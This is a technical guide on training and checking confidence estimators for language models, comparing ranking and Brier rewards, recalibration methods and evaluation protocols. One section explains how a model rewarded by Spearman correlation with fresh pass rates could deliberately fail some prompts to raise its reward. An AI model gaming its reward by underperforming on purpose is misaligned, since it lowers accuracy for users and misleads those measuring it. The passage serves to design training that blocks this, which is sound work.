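Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's losses to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so making an overconfident model's low-confidence outputs more likely also makes right answers less likely. They prove that the accuracy and calibration gradients then point in partly opposite directions. But the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, while RLCR compares each confidence with the correctness of its own answer. At a confidence of 0.9, RLCR's Brier term is −0.01 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one, so it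 favours right answers from a highly confident model. The weak reward for being right at low confidence seems a better explanation, because it would cause the losses on the hardest problems.

The version of DCPO trained only on pass rates is the closest to the team's situation. On MATH-500 and the two AIME tests, its AUROC was 0.87, 0.85 and 0.84, compared with 0.86, 0.83 and 0.72 for the version trained only on right-or-wrong labels. Prompt-level labels were at least as good for ranking answers across problems. But calibration was worse on the 2025 AIME problems, where ECE was 0.43 with pass rates and 0.14 with right-or-wrong labels. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the AIME figures are rough.

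The linear reward may be part of the problem. Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward isn't a proper scoring rule. With pass rates as labels, the model earns the most by reporting the median pass rate among prompts it can't tell apart, which is too high when most of them are easy. The mixed target has a similar problem. If a prompt has a pass rate of 0.7 and the model can't tell which answers are right, the target is 0.85 seven times in ten and 0.35 otherwise. On average, the linear reward is highest at a confidence of 0.85, while squared error is lowest at 0.7. The team can keep the separate updates and use the Brier reward instead, although Ma and colleagues didn't test that combination.

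Separate updates still change the same weights, so training confidence can lower accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained confidence on outputs that didn't come from the current model, accuracy fell to 56.3%. Freezing the answering model removes this risk.

But a frozen model still needs a good estimator. Ma and colleagues trained a small network on the pass rates of a finished GRPO model, and its average AUROC was only 0.58. They conclude that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representations too much for later calibration to repair. However, the network took only the probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each step as input, not the hidden states, so its result is weak evidence of how well a probe would do.

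### Whether ranking rewards invite the same trick

Tan and colleagues didn't test ranking rewards, but suppose we train a model's answers and confidence together and reward the Spearman correlation between its confidence and fresh pass rates. A model that fails every prompt would get no reward, because all the labels tie. Training therefore shouldn't collapse completely the way the Brier-only runs did.

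However, a model can raise its ranking reward by failing some prompts. Suppose two prompts have true pass rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model correctly gives the first one higher confidence. With eight new answers to each, the measured pass rates match that order only 72% of the time. If the model deliberately fails the second prompt, they match it more than 99.9% of the time. The ranking reward goes up while average accuracy falls from 50% to 30%. AUROC on individual answers has the same weakness and would rise from 0.60 to 0.86 in this example.

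RLSR avoids the problem because its reward is always positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. CARE's coverage term doesn't rule the problem out, but CARE had the same accuracy on maths as RLCR.

The model gains nothing by answering badly when the labels are stored pass rates. If the team instead grades new answers during training, it should apply the ranking reward only to the confidence tokens, as DCPO does with its calibration reward.

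## Choose between ranking and calibration, or combine them

Take four prompts and two estimators that fail in opposite ways.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Spearman | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | | |
| Inflated estimator | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.186 |
| Constant estimator | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.050 |

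A Spearman reward favours the inflated estimator, and a Brier reward favours the constant one. But the team can correct only the inflated estimator after training, because replacing each score $s$ with $20s-18.9$ gives exactly the true pass rates. Any formula applied to the constant estimator still gives all four prompts the same number, and 0.6 is already the best single number for them.

### A ranking reward doesn't fix the scale

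Changing the scale of the scores doesn't affect the Spearman correlation if the prompts stay in the same order. The inflated estimator would earn the same reward if it output 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Whether the final scores are high or low depends mostly on the scores the model tended to give before training.

DPO has a similar gap, because its loss doesn't change if the log-probabilities of both outputs in a pair fall by the same amount. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, argue that this lets a model's probabilities drift away from its accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B on five multiple-choice tasks, first with supervised learning and then with DPO, and used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. DPO raised ECE on four of the tasks, but only by between 0.02 and 1.55 percentage points, and lowered it by 2.27 points on the fifth. This is weak evidence that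 the drift is large in practice. The supervised model's ECE was already between 22 and 28 points, so most of the miscalibration was present before DPO.

### When the missing scale helps

A reward that doesn't depend on scale is useful when the labels have the right order but the wrong values, as a judge model's labels often do. If a lenient judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a calibration reward would teach the estimator to state a confidence of 0.565 for prompt 4, which the model answers correctly only 30% of the time. A Spearman reward would still teach the estimator to rank the prompts in the right order.

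This advantage is smaller than it looks, because an estimator that learned the judge's labels perfectly would still rank the prompts correctly, and the team could adjust its values afterwards.

Ranking helps more when the labels come from sources with different scales. Suppose the lenient judge grades the maths prompts, and a strict judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones grades the coding prompts. A maths prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 gets a label of 0.675, and a coding prompt with a pass rate of 0.7 gets 0.575. A calibration reward would teach the estimator to rank these two prompts in the wrong order. The team can avoid this by computing Spearman only among prompts that the same judge graded. But then the reward doesn't train the estimator to compare maths prompts with coding prompts, so the team should grade some prompts of both kinds properly and check how the scores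 compare.

A ranking loss can also help a simple probe. A logistic probe assumes that the pass rate follows a particular S-shaped curve as the probe's raw score rises. If the real curve has a different shape, fitting the logistic one can bias the estimates, as Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) point out in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*. They train the linear score to rank well and then learn the curve from data. This matters less for a language model that writes its own confidence, because it can already produce any curve.

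### Match the objective to the use

If a reviewer has time to check 20% of the prompts, the team only needs to find the 20% with the lowest pass rates. A ranking reward suits this use because only the order of the scores matters. For live requests, the team can set the cutoff at the 20th percentile of recent scores, which requires no grading. It should update the cutoff regularly, since a run of harder requests would otherwise send the reviewer too many cases.

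Dividing up a sampling budget is less simple. *TRACE* argues that order matters more than calibration here because the allocation depends on which prompts are harder than others. That is true of a rule such as "draw twice as many samples for the hardest quarter of the prompts", but the allocation rule in *TRACE* uses the predicted pass rates themselves. It looks for prompts whose rollouts will include both right and wrong answers, because GRPO learns nothing from the others. With a predicted pass rate of $v$ and $m$ rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is

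$$1-v^m-(1-v)^m,$$

which is highest at $v=0.5$. These are the chances for eight rollouts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the true pass rates | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Using the inflated scores | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The inflated scores rank the prompts perfectly, but a rule that targets medium difficulty would choose prompt 4 when prompt 3 is better. Such a rule therefore needs a calibration reward or recalibrated scores.

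*TRACE* trained its predictor with squared error, so its results don't show that ranking alone would have worked. With Qwen3-8B on questions that require several searches, replacing uniform allocation with allocation based on the predictions raised the share of prompts with mixed outcomes from 42.8% to 52.3% and accuracy from 49.5% to 50.6%.

To keep the error rate within a fixed limit, such as 5%, a team needs a good ranking of answers and one cutoff. It can choose the cutoff on a set of graded prompts, but it should check the error rate on a second set, because the best of many cutoffs will look better on the first set than it is. Even if none of the accepted answers are wrong, the team needs 59 of them, each to a different prompt, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

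Rescaling confidence scores won't help if they rank answers badly. In the medical exam test by Luo and colleagues, the model trained only for correctness missed the 75% accuracy target because only 66.6% of its most confident answers were right. They then applied temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses the scores without reordering them. The highest confidence dropped to 0.62, but accuracy at that level was still 66.6%. A reward based on AURC is a sensible choice for meeting an accuracy target, although Luo and colleagues warn that AURC averages over all cutoffs and doesn't guarantee good coverage at a particular cutoff.

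Decisions based on expected cost usually need probabilities. Suppose a review costs £4 and an uncaught mistake costs £20. Sending a prompt to a reviewer saves money on average when $20(1-p)>4$, which means the pass rate $p$ is below 0.8. The inflated estimator gives prompt 4 a confidence of 0.96, so the team would expect to lose £0.80 by accepting the answer, but it would actually lose £14 on average.

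If every mistake cost £20, a single cutoff on the ranking would still be enough. But if one mistake costs £5 and another costs £100, the break-even pass rates are 0.2 and 0.96, and the team has to know whether each prompt's pass rate is above its own break-even rate. For that, it needs a calibration reward, or a ranking reward followed by recalibration.

Showing a probability to users is the most demanding use, because every number they might see should be accurate. It also requires discrimination, since users learn nothing about their own question from a constant 0.6. The wording should match the labels too. With prompt-level labels, the team can say that the model solves about 70% of questions like this one. Saying "this answer is 70% likely to be right" would suggest that the estimate was based on the answer itself.

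### How the Brier score splits in two

The Brier score combines an error that recalibration can remove with one that it can't. Group together all the prompts that receive the same confidence $c$, and let $m(c)$ be the model's accuracy on them. Then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(c-y)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[(c-m(c))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[m(c)(1-m(c))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

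Refinement error is low when, among prompts that share a score, the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The split for the two estimators above is as follows.

| | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score against single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated estimator | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.376 |
| Constant estimator | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

After perfect recalibration, the inflated estimator would have a better Brier score than the constant estimator, 0.190 against 0.240. The 0.190 comes entirely from randomness in which answer the model gives. The constant estimator has an extra 0.050 because it treats easy and hard prompts alike.

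*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for any proper scoring rule, refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, and calibration error is the loss that recalibration removes. The team can therefore estimate both by scoring the confidence estimator before and after recalibration. In the earlier comparison by Yang and colleagues, calibration error measured this way made up more than half of the Brier score of Qwen3-8B's verbalized confidence.

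Berta and colleagues argue that training should focus on refinement and that calibration should be left until afterwards. Recalibration can fix the scale of the scores without harming their order, but no later adjustment to the scores can recover a distinction the estimator never learned. They also found that refinement error and calibration error reach their minimums at different points in training. A network often becomes overconfident while it is still getting better at telling cases apart, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss is a compromise between the two errors.

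They tested this by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, rather than the lowest raw loss. This gave a lower test loss for two image networks on three datasets, even though both versions used temperature scaling at the end. It also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples each. The results were noisier on smaller datasets.

This is good evidence for how to choose a checkpoint, but not for choosing a ranking reward, because Berta and colleagues used ordinary classification losses and changed only when they stopped training. A Brier reward also trains the estimator to separate easy prompts from hard ones, because refinement error is part of the Brier score.

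Spearman correlation is also an imperfect measure of refinement. Suppose four prompts have pass rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. An estimator that swaps the first two has a Spearman correlation of 0.8, and so does one that swaps the middle two. After the best recalibration that keeps each estimator's order, the first swap adds 0.0003 to the mean squared error and the second adds 0.02. A team that needs probabilities should therefore compare checkpoints by their Brier score after recalibration, even if it trained them with a Spearman reward.

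### Recalibrate with isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing set of values that best fits the measured pass rates:

1. Set aside graded prompts that the estimator didn't train on, and score them.
2. Sort the prompts by score and list their pass rates in that order.
3. Wherever a pass rate is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average.
4. If that creates a new drop, average the whole group with its neighbour, and repeat until the values never fall.
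5. For a new score that lies between two old ones, draw a straight line between their values.

Here is an example with six prompts.

| Score | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pass rate | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Final value | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

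A new prompt with a score of 0.96 would get a probability of 0.625, halfway between 0.5 and 0.75.

Menon and colleagues use this method after training with a ranking loss. They prove that if an estimator ranks perfectly and is calibrated, its scores must equal the true probabilities. This is because a perfect ranking already separates prompts with different pass rates, so the estimator only has to learn which pass rate corresponds to each score.

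A single prompt can determine the probability at the top of the scale. In the example, the model solved one prompt eight times out of eight, so every new prompt that scores 0.99 or more gets a probability of 1. The team can limit this by averaging at least the top 20 or so prompts together.

Merging also creates ties, such as the three values of 0.5. Menon and colleagues suggest breaking them with the original scores. The team can do the same by keeping both scores, using the raw one to sort prompts and the recalibrated one for anything that requires a probability.

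### Recalibrate with Platt scaling

Platt scaling assumes an S-shaped curve and fits only two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{probability}=\sigma(as+b).$$

The team can fit them by ordinary logistic regression, with the score as the only input and the pass rate as the target. For the inflated estimator, the best fit is approximately

$$\sigma\bigl(96\,(s-0.975)+0.52\bigr).$$

This turns 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 into 0.88, 0.73, 0.51 and 0.28, and cuts the mean squared error from 0.186 to about 0.0005. The order stays the same as long as $a$ is positive.

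Temperature scaling is a simpler related method that multiplies the log-odds of each score by one positive number. It has no equivalent of $b$, so it can't move a score across 0.5. For example, the inflated estimator gives 0.96 to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.3, and no temperature can lower that score below 0.5. Berta and colleagues also note that temperature scaling needs an added intercept when one outcome is more common than the other, as is usually true of a model's right and wrong answers.

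### How many graded prompts recalibration takes

A team with 10,000 stored pass rates can hold some back for calibration. But if the training labels came from a judge or from agreement among samples, the team has to grade answers to new prompts, so the number of prompts needed for calibration matters.

Suppose the prompts with similar scores have true pass rates with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the team grades eight answers to each. With $n$ such prompts, the standard error of their average pass rate is about

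$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2+0.2/8}{n}},$$

where 0.2 is a typical value of $p(1-p)$. For 50 prompts, this is 0.03. So 500 graded prompts would let the team estimate ten levels of confidence to within about 0.06 each. With 100 prompts, there are only ten at each level, and the margin grows to about 0.14.

Platt scaling fits two parameters to all the prompts, so it can work with 100 or 200. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it can also fit noise. It is a better choice with 1,000 prompts or more, or when a plot shows that the Platt curve fits badly.

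### What happens when the data change

Recalibration stays accurate only if each score keeps corresponding to the same solve rate. If the model solves 75% of the old prompts that score 0.97 but only 50% of the new ones, the recalibration map will still return 0.75.

Parikh and colleagues report that temperature scaling lowered ECE slightly on all five tasks when they trained and tested on the same task, but raised it on four of the five when they trained on general exam questions instead. On one of the two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, ECE rose from 17 to 34 points. However, they also chose answers differently in the temperature-scaling runs, which changed accuracy, so temperature scaling may not explain the whole increase.

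If the new prompts are harder but the order still holds, keeping $a$ and refitting $b$ may be enough. The team can grade one answer to each of 100 new prompts and set $b$ so that the average probability matches the measured accuracy, which will have a standard error of up to 0.05. If the order has changed too, the estimator needs retraining. The team should repeat the check whenever it updates the answering model, because even a better model makes the old map wrong.

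### Add the two rewards together

The team can also train on both objectives at once. If $S_i$ is the Spearman correlation with the other prompts held fixed, the combined reward is

$$R_i=S_i-\lambda\,(c_i-\hat p_i)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the calibration term. With accurate pass rates, both terms are highest when every confidence equals its pass rate. The weight therefore affects which mistakes remain after imperfect training, but not the ideal result.

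The main benefit of adding a calibration term is that it distinguishes between confidences that get the same ranking reward. In the earlier five-prompt example, confidences of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.75 for the prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 all got a Spearman reward of 1. Their squared errors are 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.0625, so 0.55 gets the highest combined reward of the three.

A weight of 1 doesn't give the two terms equal influence. In a pool of 64 prompts, moving one prompt 16 places out of a perfect order lowers Spearman by 0.006. Stating 0.7 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 adds a squared error of 0.04, more than six times as much. The team can find a reasonable weight by measuring both terms:

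1. Before training, sample a group of confidences for each of a few hundred prompts and compute the two terms separately.
2. Find the standard deviation of each term within each group, and average it over the prompts.
3. Divide the average for Spearman by the average for squared error. This is the value of $\lambda$ that gives them roughly equal influence.
4. Run short training runs with a quarter of that value, the value itself and four times the value, and also with each reward alone.
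5. Compare the results on held-out prompts, using the measure that matters for the intended use.

As with other mixed rewards, the team should not divide the total reward by each group's standard deviation. When every candidate in a group has the same Spearman reward, only the calibration term varies, so dividing would scale that term up to full strength regardless of its weight.

Parikh and colleagues offer some evidence that a combined objective can work. Their method, CATTO (Calibration Aware Token-level Training Objective), adds a calibration term to the DPO loss. Compared with DPO alone, it lowered ECE by 2.2 to 7.6 points on the five tasks and changed accuracy by −1.3 to +3.2 points. But ECE was still between 15 and 26 points, far too high to read the confidence as a probability.

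The form of the calibration term may be one reason. For a token with confidence $c$ and an estimated chance $z$ of being correct, the term is

$$z(1-c)+(1-z)c.$$

For a fixed $z$, this term is a straight line in $c$, so it pushes confidence to 0 or 1, as the linear reward in the previous section does. Parikh and colleagues prefer it because its gradient stays small when $z$ is noisy, and it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on all five tasks. But they computed $z$ from the model's own probabilities with a formula that can only return values between 0.27 and 0.73, so neither loss had an accurate target. A team with real pass rates has a better target and can use the Brier term.

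They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the added term cannot reverse the preferences that DPO learns if

$$\lambda<\frac{2\Delta}{|y|},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in DPO score between a preferred and a rejected output, and $|y|$ is the length of the output in tokens. For a gap of 1 and an output of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.02. The team can't know $\Delta$ before training, so the formula is mainly a warning to use smaller weights for longer outputs when the calibration loss applies to every token.

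If a team has true pass rates for only some prompts, it could apply the ranking term to every prompt and the calibration term only to the prompts with pass rates. It could instead use those pass rates to recalibrate the estimator after training. For most teams, recalibration is the better option to try first because it is easier to inspect and takes seconds to redo when the data change.

### Which objective to use

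The table is meant for teams that have already compared any proxy labels with true pass rates on a few hundred prompts. The graded set in the third column is separate from the training prompts.

| Training labels | Use | Graded set available? | Training objective | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pass rates | Defer a fixed share | Not needed | Spearman, with Brier as a simpler baseline | Use the raw order |
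| Accurate pass rates | Stay under an error limit | Yes | Change in AURC, or Spearman | Set a cutoff on one graded set and check it on another |
| Accurate pass rates | Weigh costs, target medium difficulty or show a probability | Yes | Brier or logarithmic, with a Spearman term if the order is weak | Recalibrate if it lowers the held-out Brier score |
| Accurate pass rates | Weigh costs, target medium difficulty or show a probability | No | Brier or logarithmic | Use the scores as they are, and collect grades in deployment |
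| Right order, wrong values | Defer a fixed share | Not needed | Spearman, computed within each label source | Use the raw order |
| Right order, wrong values | Any use that needs a cutoff or a probability | Yes | Spearman, computed within each label source | Set a cutoff, or use Platt scaling or isotonic regression |
| Right order, wrong values | Any use that needs a cutoff or a probability | No | No reward can supply the scale | Grade 100 to 500 prompts first |
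| Wrong order for many prompts | Any | Either | None yet | Fix the labels before training |

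## Check the trained estimator and find what went wrong

A rising training reward shows only that the estimator is improving on its training prompts. The team also needs to test it on prompts not used in training, using the same test for every version so that the results are comparable.

### A test protocol

1. Before training, set aside 500 prompts for testing and another 500 for fitting the recalibration map. Keep near-copies, such as one word problem with different numbers, in the same group.
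2. Sample 64 answers to each test prompt with the deployment settings, grade them and keep the answers this time. Eight answers are enough for each recalibration prompt.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between confidence and pass rate, and write the noise ceiling from the split-sample method beside it. Do this for all the test prompts and for each dataset separately.
4. Compute the Brier score against the pass rates and the ECE, before and after recalibration.
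5. If the estimator sees the answer, score eight of the kept answers to each prompt and compute AUROC only between answers to the same prompt.
6. Put a bootstrap interval around every result.

If training changed the answering model, the team should sample the 64 answers from the trained model and compare their accuracy with the old model's, because a reward based only on the Brier score can severely reduce accuracy.

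A Brier score also needs a baseline. Yang and colleagues use uniformly random confidence scores, which have an expected Brier score of

$$\frac13-\bar p+\bar p^2+V,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average pass rate and $V$ is the variance of the pass rates. A constant score equal to $\bar p$ gets just $V$. If pass rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, random scores get 0.167 and the constant gets 0.083, so the constant is the baseline to beat.

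Even a perfectly calibrated estimator has an expected ECE above zero on a finite test set. Suppose the team uses ten bins of 50 prompts, and the true pass rates within each bin have a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected ECE is then about 0.02 with 64 graded answers per prompt and about 0.05 with one.

For the bootstrap, the team draws a sample of 500 prompts at random from the 500 test prompts, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. After 2,000 samples, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each sample must include all the answers to every drawn prompt, because answers to the same prompt aren't independent. Treating all 32,000 answers as independent would make the interval for average accuracy nearly five times too narrow when pass rates are evenly spread. To compare two estimators, the team should compute the measure for both on the same samples and use the interval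 for the difference.

A Spearman correlation of 0.6 has a bootstrap interval of roughly ±0.06 with 500 prompts, and about ±0.14 with only 100 prompts from one dataset. This interval leaves out variation between training runs, which can be larger.

The same-prompt AUROC will probably be close to 0.5 after training on pass rates. This isn't a fault if the team only wants to rank prompts.

These are some common patterns in the results.

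| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman near its ceiling, Brier score poor before recalibration and good after | The scale is wrong | Keep the recalibration map |
| Spearman high on training prompts and low on test prompts | The estimator has memorised prompts | Add prompts, or stop training earlier |
| Spearman low on both | The reward gives too little signal, or the estimator lacks the information | Check that rewards differ within groups, and try a probe with squared error |
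| High correlation with the proxy labels, low with graded pass rates | The labels have the wrong order | Fix the labels before training again |

The remaining failures are harder to see because most of the headline numbers can look good.

### Confidence collapses onto a few values

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. The correlation between the model's confidence and the pass rate rose from 0.18 to 0.52. But in one comparison on 500 questions, the trained model used only seven different confidence values, and Qwen2.5-7B used eight after the same training. Qwen had the lower ECE, 0.039 against 0.133, although most of its confidence values were low.

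The paper also gives pass rates by confidence bin for 500 questions. The average confidence in each occupied bin works out to a round number, so each bin probably holds a single confidence value.

| Stated confidence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 22 | 97 | 137 | 182 | 5 | 57 |
| Average pass rate | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The ranking is almost perfect but coarse. Because 182 questions share the score 0.6, a system that sends the lowest-scoring questions to a person could send 51% or 88% of all questions, but no percentage in between.

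The simplest signs of collapse are the number of different values and the share of prompts that get the most common one, which is 36% here. A better measure is the effective number of values,

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_v q_v\ln q_v\Bigr),$$

where $q_v$ is the share of prompts with score $v$. Rare values hardly affect it. It is 4.4 for this table, and it would be 6 if the six values were equally common.

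One cause is that models write a narrow range of confidence scores before training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers per maths question from each of three models. Fewer than 5% of the confidence scores were below 0.5, and wrong answers also got high scores.

Reinforcement learning has trouble escaping from this, because it can reward only the scores that the model samples. If the model writes score $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected reward for that score is $u_i$ and the average reward is $J$, then the slope of the average reward with respect to the score's logit (its raw value before conversion to a probability) is

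$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.3, and the model writes 0.9 in 98% of samples and 0.3 in the other 2%. The Brier rewards for these scores are −0.36 and 0, so the average reward is −0.353 and the slope for the correct score is $0.02\times0.353=0.007$. If the model wrote the two scores equally often, the slope would be 0.09, about 13 times as large.

Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B as they trained it with RLCR, CoCA and DCPO. On the training batches, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. On eight maths tests, however, RLCR's average AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after, so the fall on the training batches doesn't show that RLCR failed to learn a ranking. The results may differ because the training batches kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, which excluded the easiest and hardest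 questions.

A collapsed score can have a very low ECE. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the DCPO model was right 83% of the time and had an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was only 0.59. Its scores clustered around its average accuracy, much like a constant estimator's.

Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers per question and replace each stated confidence with the same mixed target as DCPO, the average of the pass rate and the right-or-wrong label. They select examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from those with right answers. Starting RLCR from this model raised the effective number of confidence values on maths from 7 to 49 and AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86, and lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. AUROC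 also rose for the four other methods they tried.

Half of that target needs answer-level labels. In a smaller comparison without reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues tried targets made from pass rates alone. AUROC on maths was 0.73, against 0.80 for the mixed target. On other tasks it was 0.57, against 0.68 for the mixed target and 0.66 for the untrained model. The model gave these confidence scores after answering. For scores given before answering, the team would probably lose little by using pass rates. Wang and colleagues did not test pass-rate targets as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

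More varied confidence values don't always make an estimator better. When Wang and colleagues skipped the balancing step, the effective number of values on maths fell from 30 to 3, but AUROC was slightly higher (0.82 against 0.80) and the Brier score was slightly better. They measured this before reinforcement learning, which is the stage where balancing is supposed to help most. A team whose estimator ranks well but uses few values should check whether the ties affect its decisions before retraining.

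Two easier remedies are worth trying first. Averaging several sampled confidences breaks many ties, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments it raised the correlation with the pass rate from 0.18 to 0.31 before training and from 0.52 to 0.56 after. This takes little extra compute if the model states its confidence before answering. A finer confidence scale also helps, up to a point. With CalibSFT followed by RLCR, AUROC on maths was 0.80 with the labels low, medium and high, 0.84 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.86 with probabilities in steps of 0.05. Reducing the steps to 0.01 added almost nothing.

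If the collapse appears only during training with a Spearman reward, tied labels may be the cause. The first thing to try is the version of the reward that doesn't favour repeated scores. CARE's variety rewards are another option, but they make the scores harder to interpret as probabilities.

### The estimator learns which dataset a prompt comes from

Suppose the test set mixes school maths, which the model usually solves, with obscure facts, which it usually gets wrong.

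| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Maths 3 | Maths 4 | Facts 1 | Facts 2 | Facts 3 | Facts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Within maths, the ranks by pass rate are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the ranks by confidence are 2, 4, 1 and 3. The squared differences add up to 10, so the Spearman correlation is $1-60/60=0$. It is also 0 within the facts. But across all eight prompts the squared differences add up to 20, and

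$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times20}{8\times63}=0.76.$$

The estimator has learned only to tell maths prompts from factual ones. Its Brier score against the pass rates is 0.009, much better than the 0.133 from giving every prompt the same confidence score. But giving every prompt its dataset's average pass rate would do better still, at 0.006.

More datasets make this worse. If $D$ datasets of equal size don't overlap in difficulty, and the estimator knows their order but ranks prompts at random within each, the expected pooled correlation in a large test set is

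$$1-\frac1{D^2}.$$

That is 0.75 for two datasets and 0.96 for five. Real datasets overlap, so the effect is usually smaller.

To expose the problem, the team can compute Spearman within each dataset and average the results. It should also compare the pooled result with the dataset-average baseline. A high correlation between each dataset's average confidence and its accuracy isn't enough. Wang and colleagues report that this correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.95 across eight maths tests when they added CalibSFT to RLCR, but it could reach 1 with no ability to rank prompts within any test. (Their AUROC figures are averages over separate datasets, so they don't have this problem.)

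Pooling can hide calibration errors too. Over five datasets, Guo and colleagues' trained Llama model had an average confidence of about 0.41 and an accuracy of about 0.39. But it was overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles, with confidence of about 0.44 and accuracy of 0.28. On TriviaQA, an easier dataset, it was underconfident, with confidence of about 0.48 and accuracy of 0.68. These errors nearly cancelled in the average.

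The likely cause is the training pool. If it contains five datasets whose label ranges don't overlap, an estimator can earn a Spearman reward of 0.96 out of 1 just by recognising the dataset, which leaves only 0.04 for ranking prompts within each one. Computing the reward within each dataset fixes this, as it does for labels from different judges. If the team also needs a single ranking across datasets, it can add a small Brier term or recalibrate each dataset separately.

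Knowing which dataset a request came from can be useful. If live requests have the same mixture of easy and hard sources, deferring requests from the hard source is a good policy. But this doesn't require a trained estimator, and it won't help if all the requests come from one source.

### The estimator learns surface cues

Long prompts may be harder on average, so an estimator can score well by measuring length. To check for this, the team can train a simple model to predict the pass rate from prompt length, the number of digits, the presence of code and the answer format, then test it on the same held-out prompts. If its Spearman correlation is close to the estimator's, the estimator may have learned little beyond these features.

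Surface cues predict errors well in some cases and poorly in others. In Hathidara's shopping tasks, step number and output length alone were a strong baseline. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from response length, number of reasoning lines, hedging words and whether the model had written a marker of uncertainty. It flagged 92.5% of the answers, and 75.4% of those were wrong, only slightly above the 72.6% error rate across all answers. A probe on the hidden states flagged 69.9%, and 88.9% of those were wrong, so surface cues explained little in that case.

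An estimator can match the baseline's score and still use different information. A partial correlation measures what is left after removing the baseline's share. If $r_{sp}$ is the rank correlation between the estimator and the pass rate, $r_{sb}$ between the estimator and the baseline, and $r_{bp}$ between the baseline and the pass rate, it is

$$\frac{r_{sp}-r_{sb}\,r_{bp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sb}^2)(1-r_{bp}^2)}}.$$

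With $r_{sp}=0.60$ and $r_{bp}=0.55$, the result is 0.29 if the estimator closely follows the baseline ($r_{sb}=0.90$) and 0.45 if it follows it loosely ($r_{sb}=0.50$).

A more direct test is to change the cue without changing the difficulty. The team can add a harmless paragraph to 100 prompts, sample new answers to confirm that the average pass rate hasn't changed, and see whether confidence drops. If it does, the team can add padded and reworded prompts to the training set with their own measured pass rates. It can also compute the ranking reward among prompts of similar length, so that relying on length no longer raises the reward.

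### The order fails on new domains

A model can become better calibrated on a new domain while its ranking gets worse. Wang and colleagues found that after CalibSFT on maths, without reinforcement learning, a model's average ECE on eight non-maths tasks fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. Before CalibSFT, the model was right on only 45% of those questions and far too confident, so lowering most of its confidence scores would be enough to improve ECE.

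RLCR after CalibSFT raised the average AUROC on those tasks to 0.71, but some results were weak. On HotpotQA, the best of the ten models trained with calibration rewards reached only 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the untrained model.

The team can check for this before deployment by training without one whole domain and testing on it, then repeating with another. They can't find the problem with a random split of prompts, because every domain in the test set also appears in the training set.

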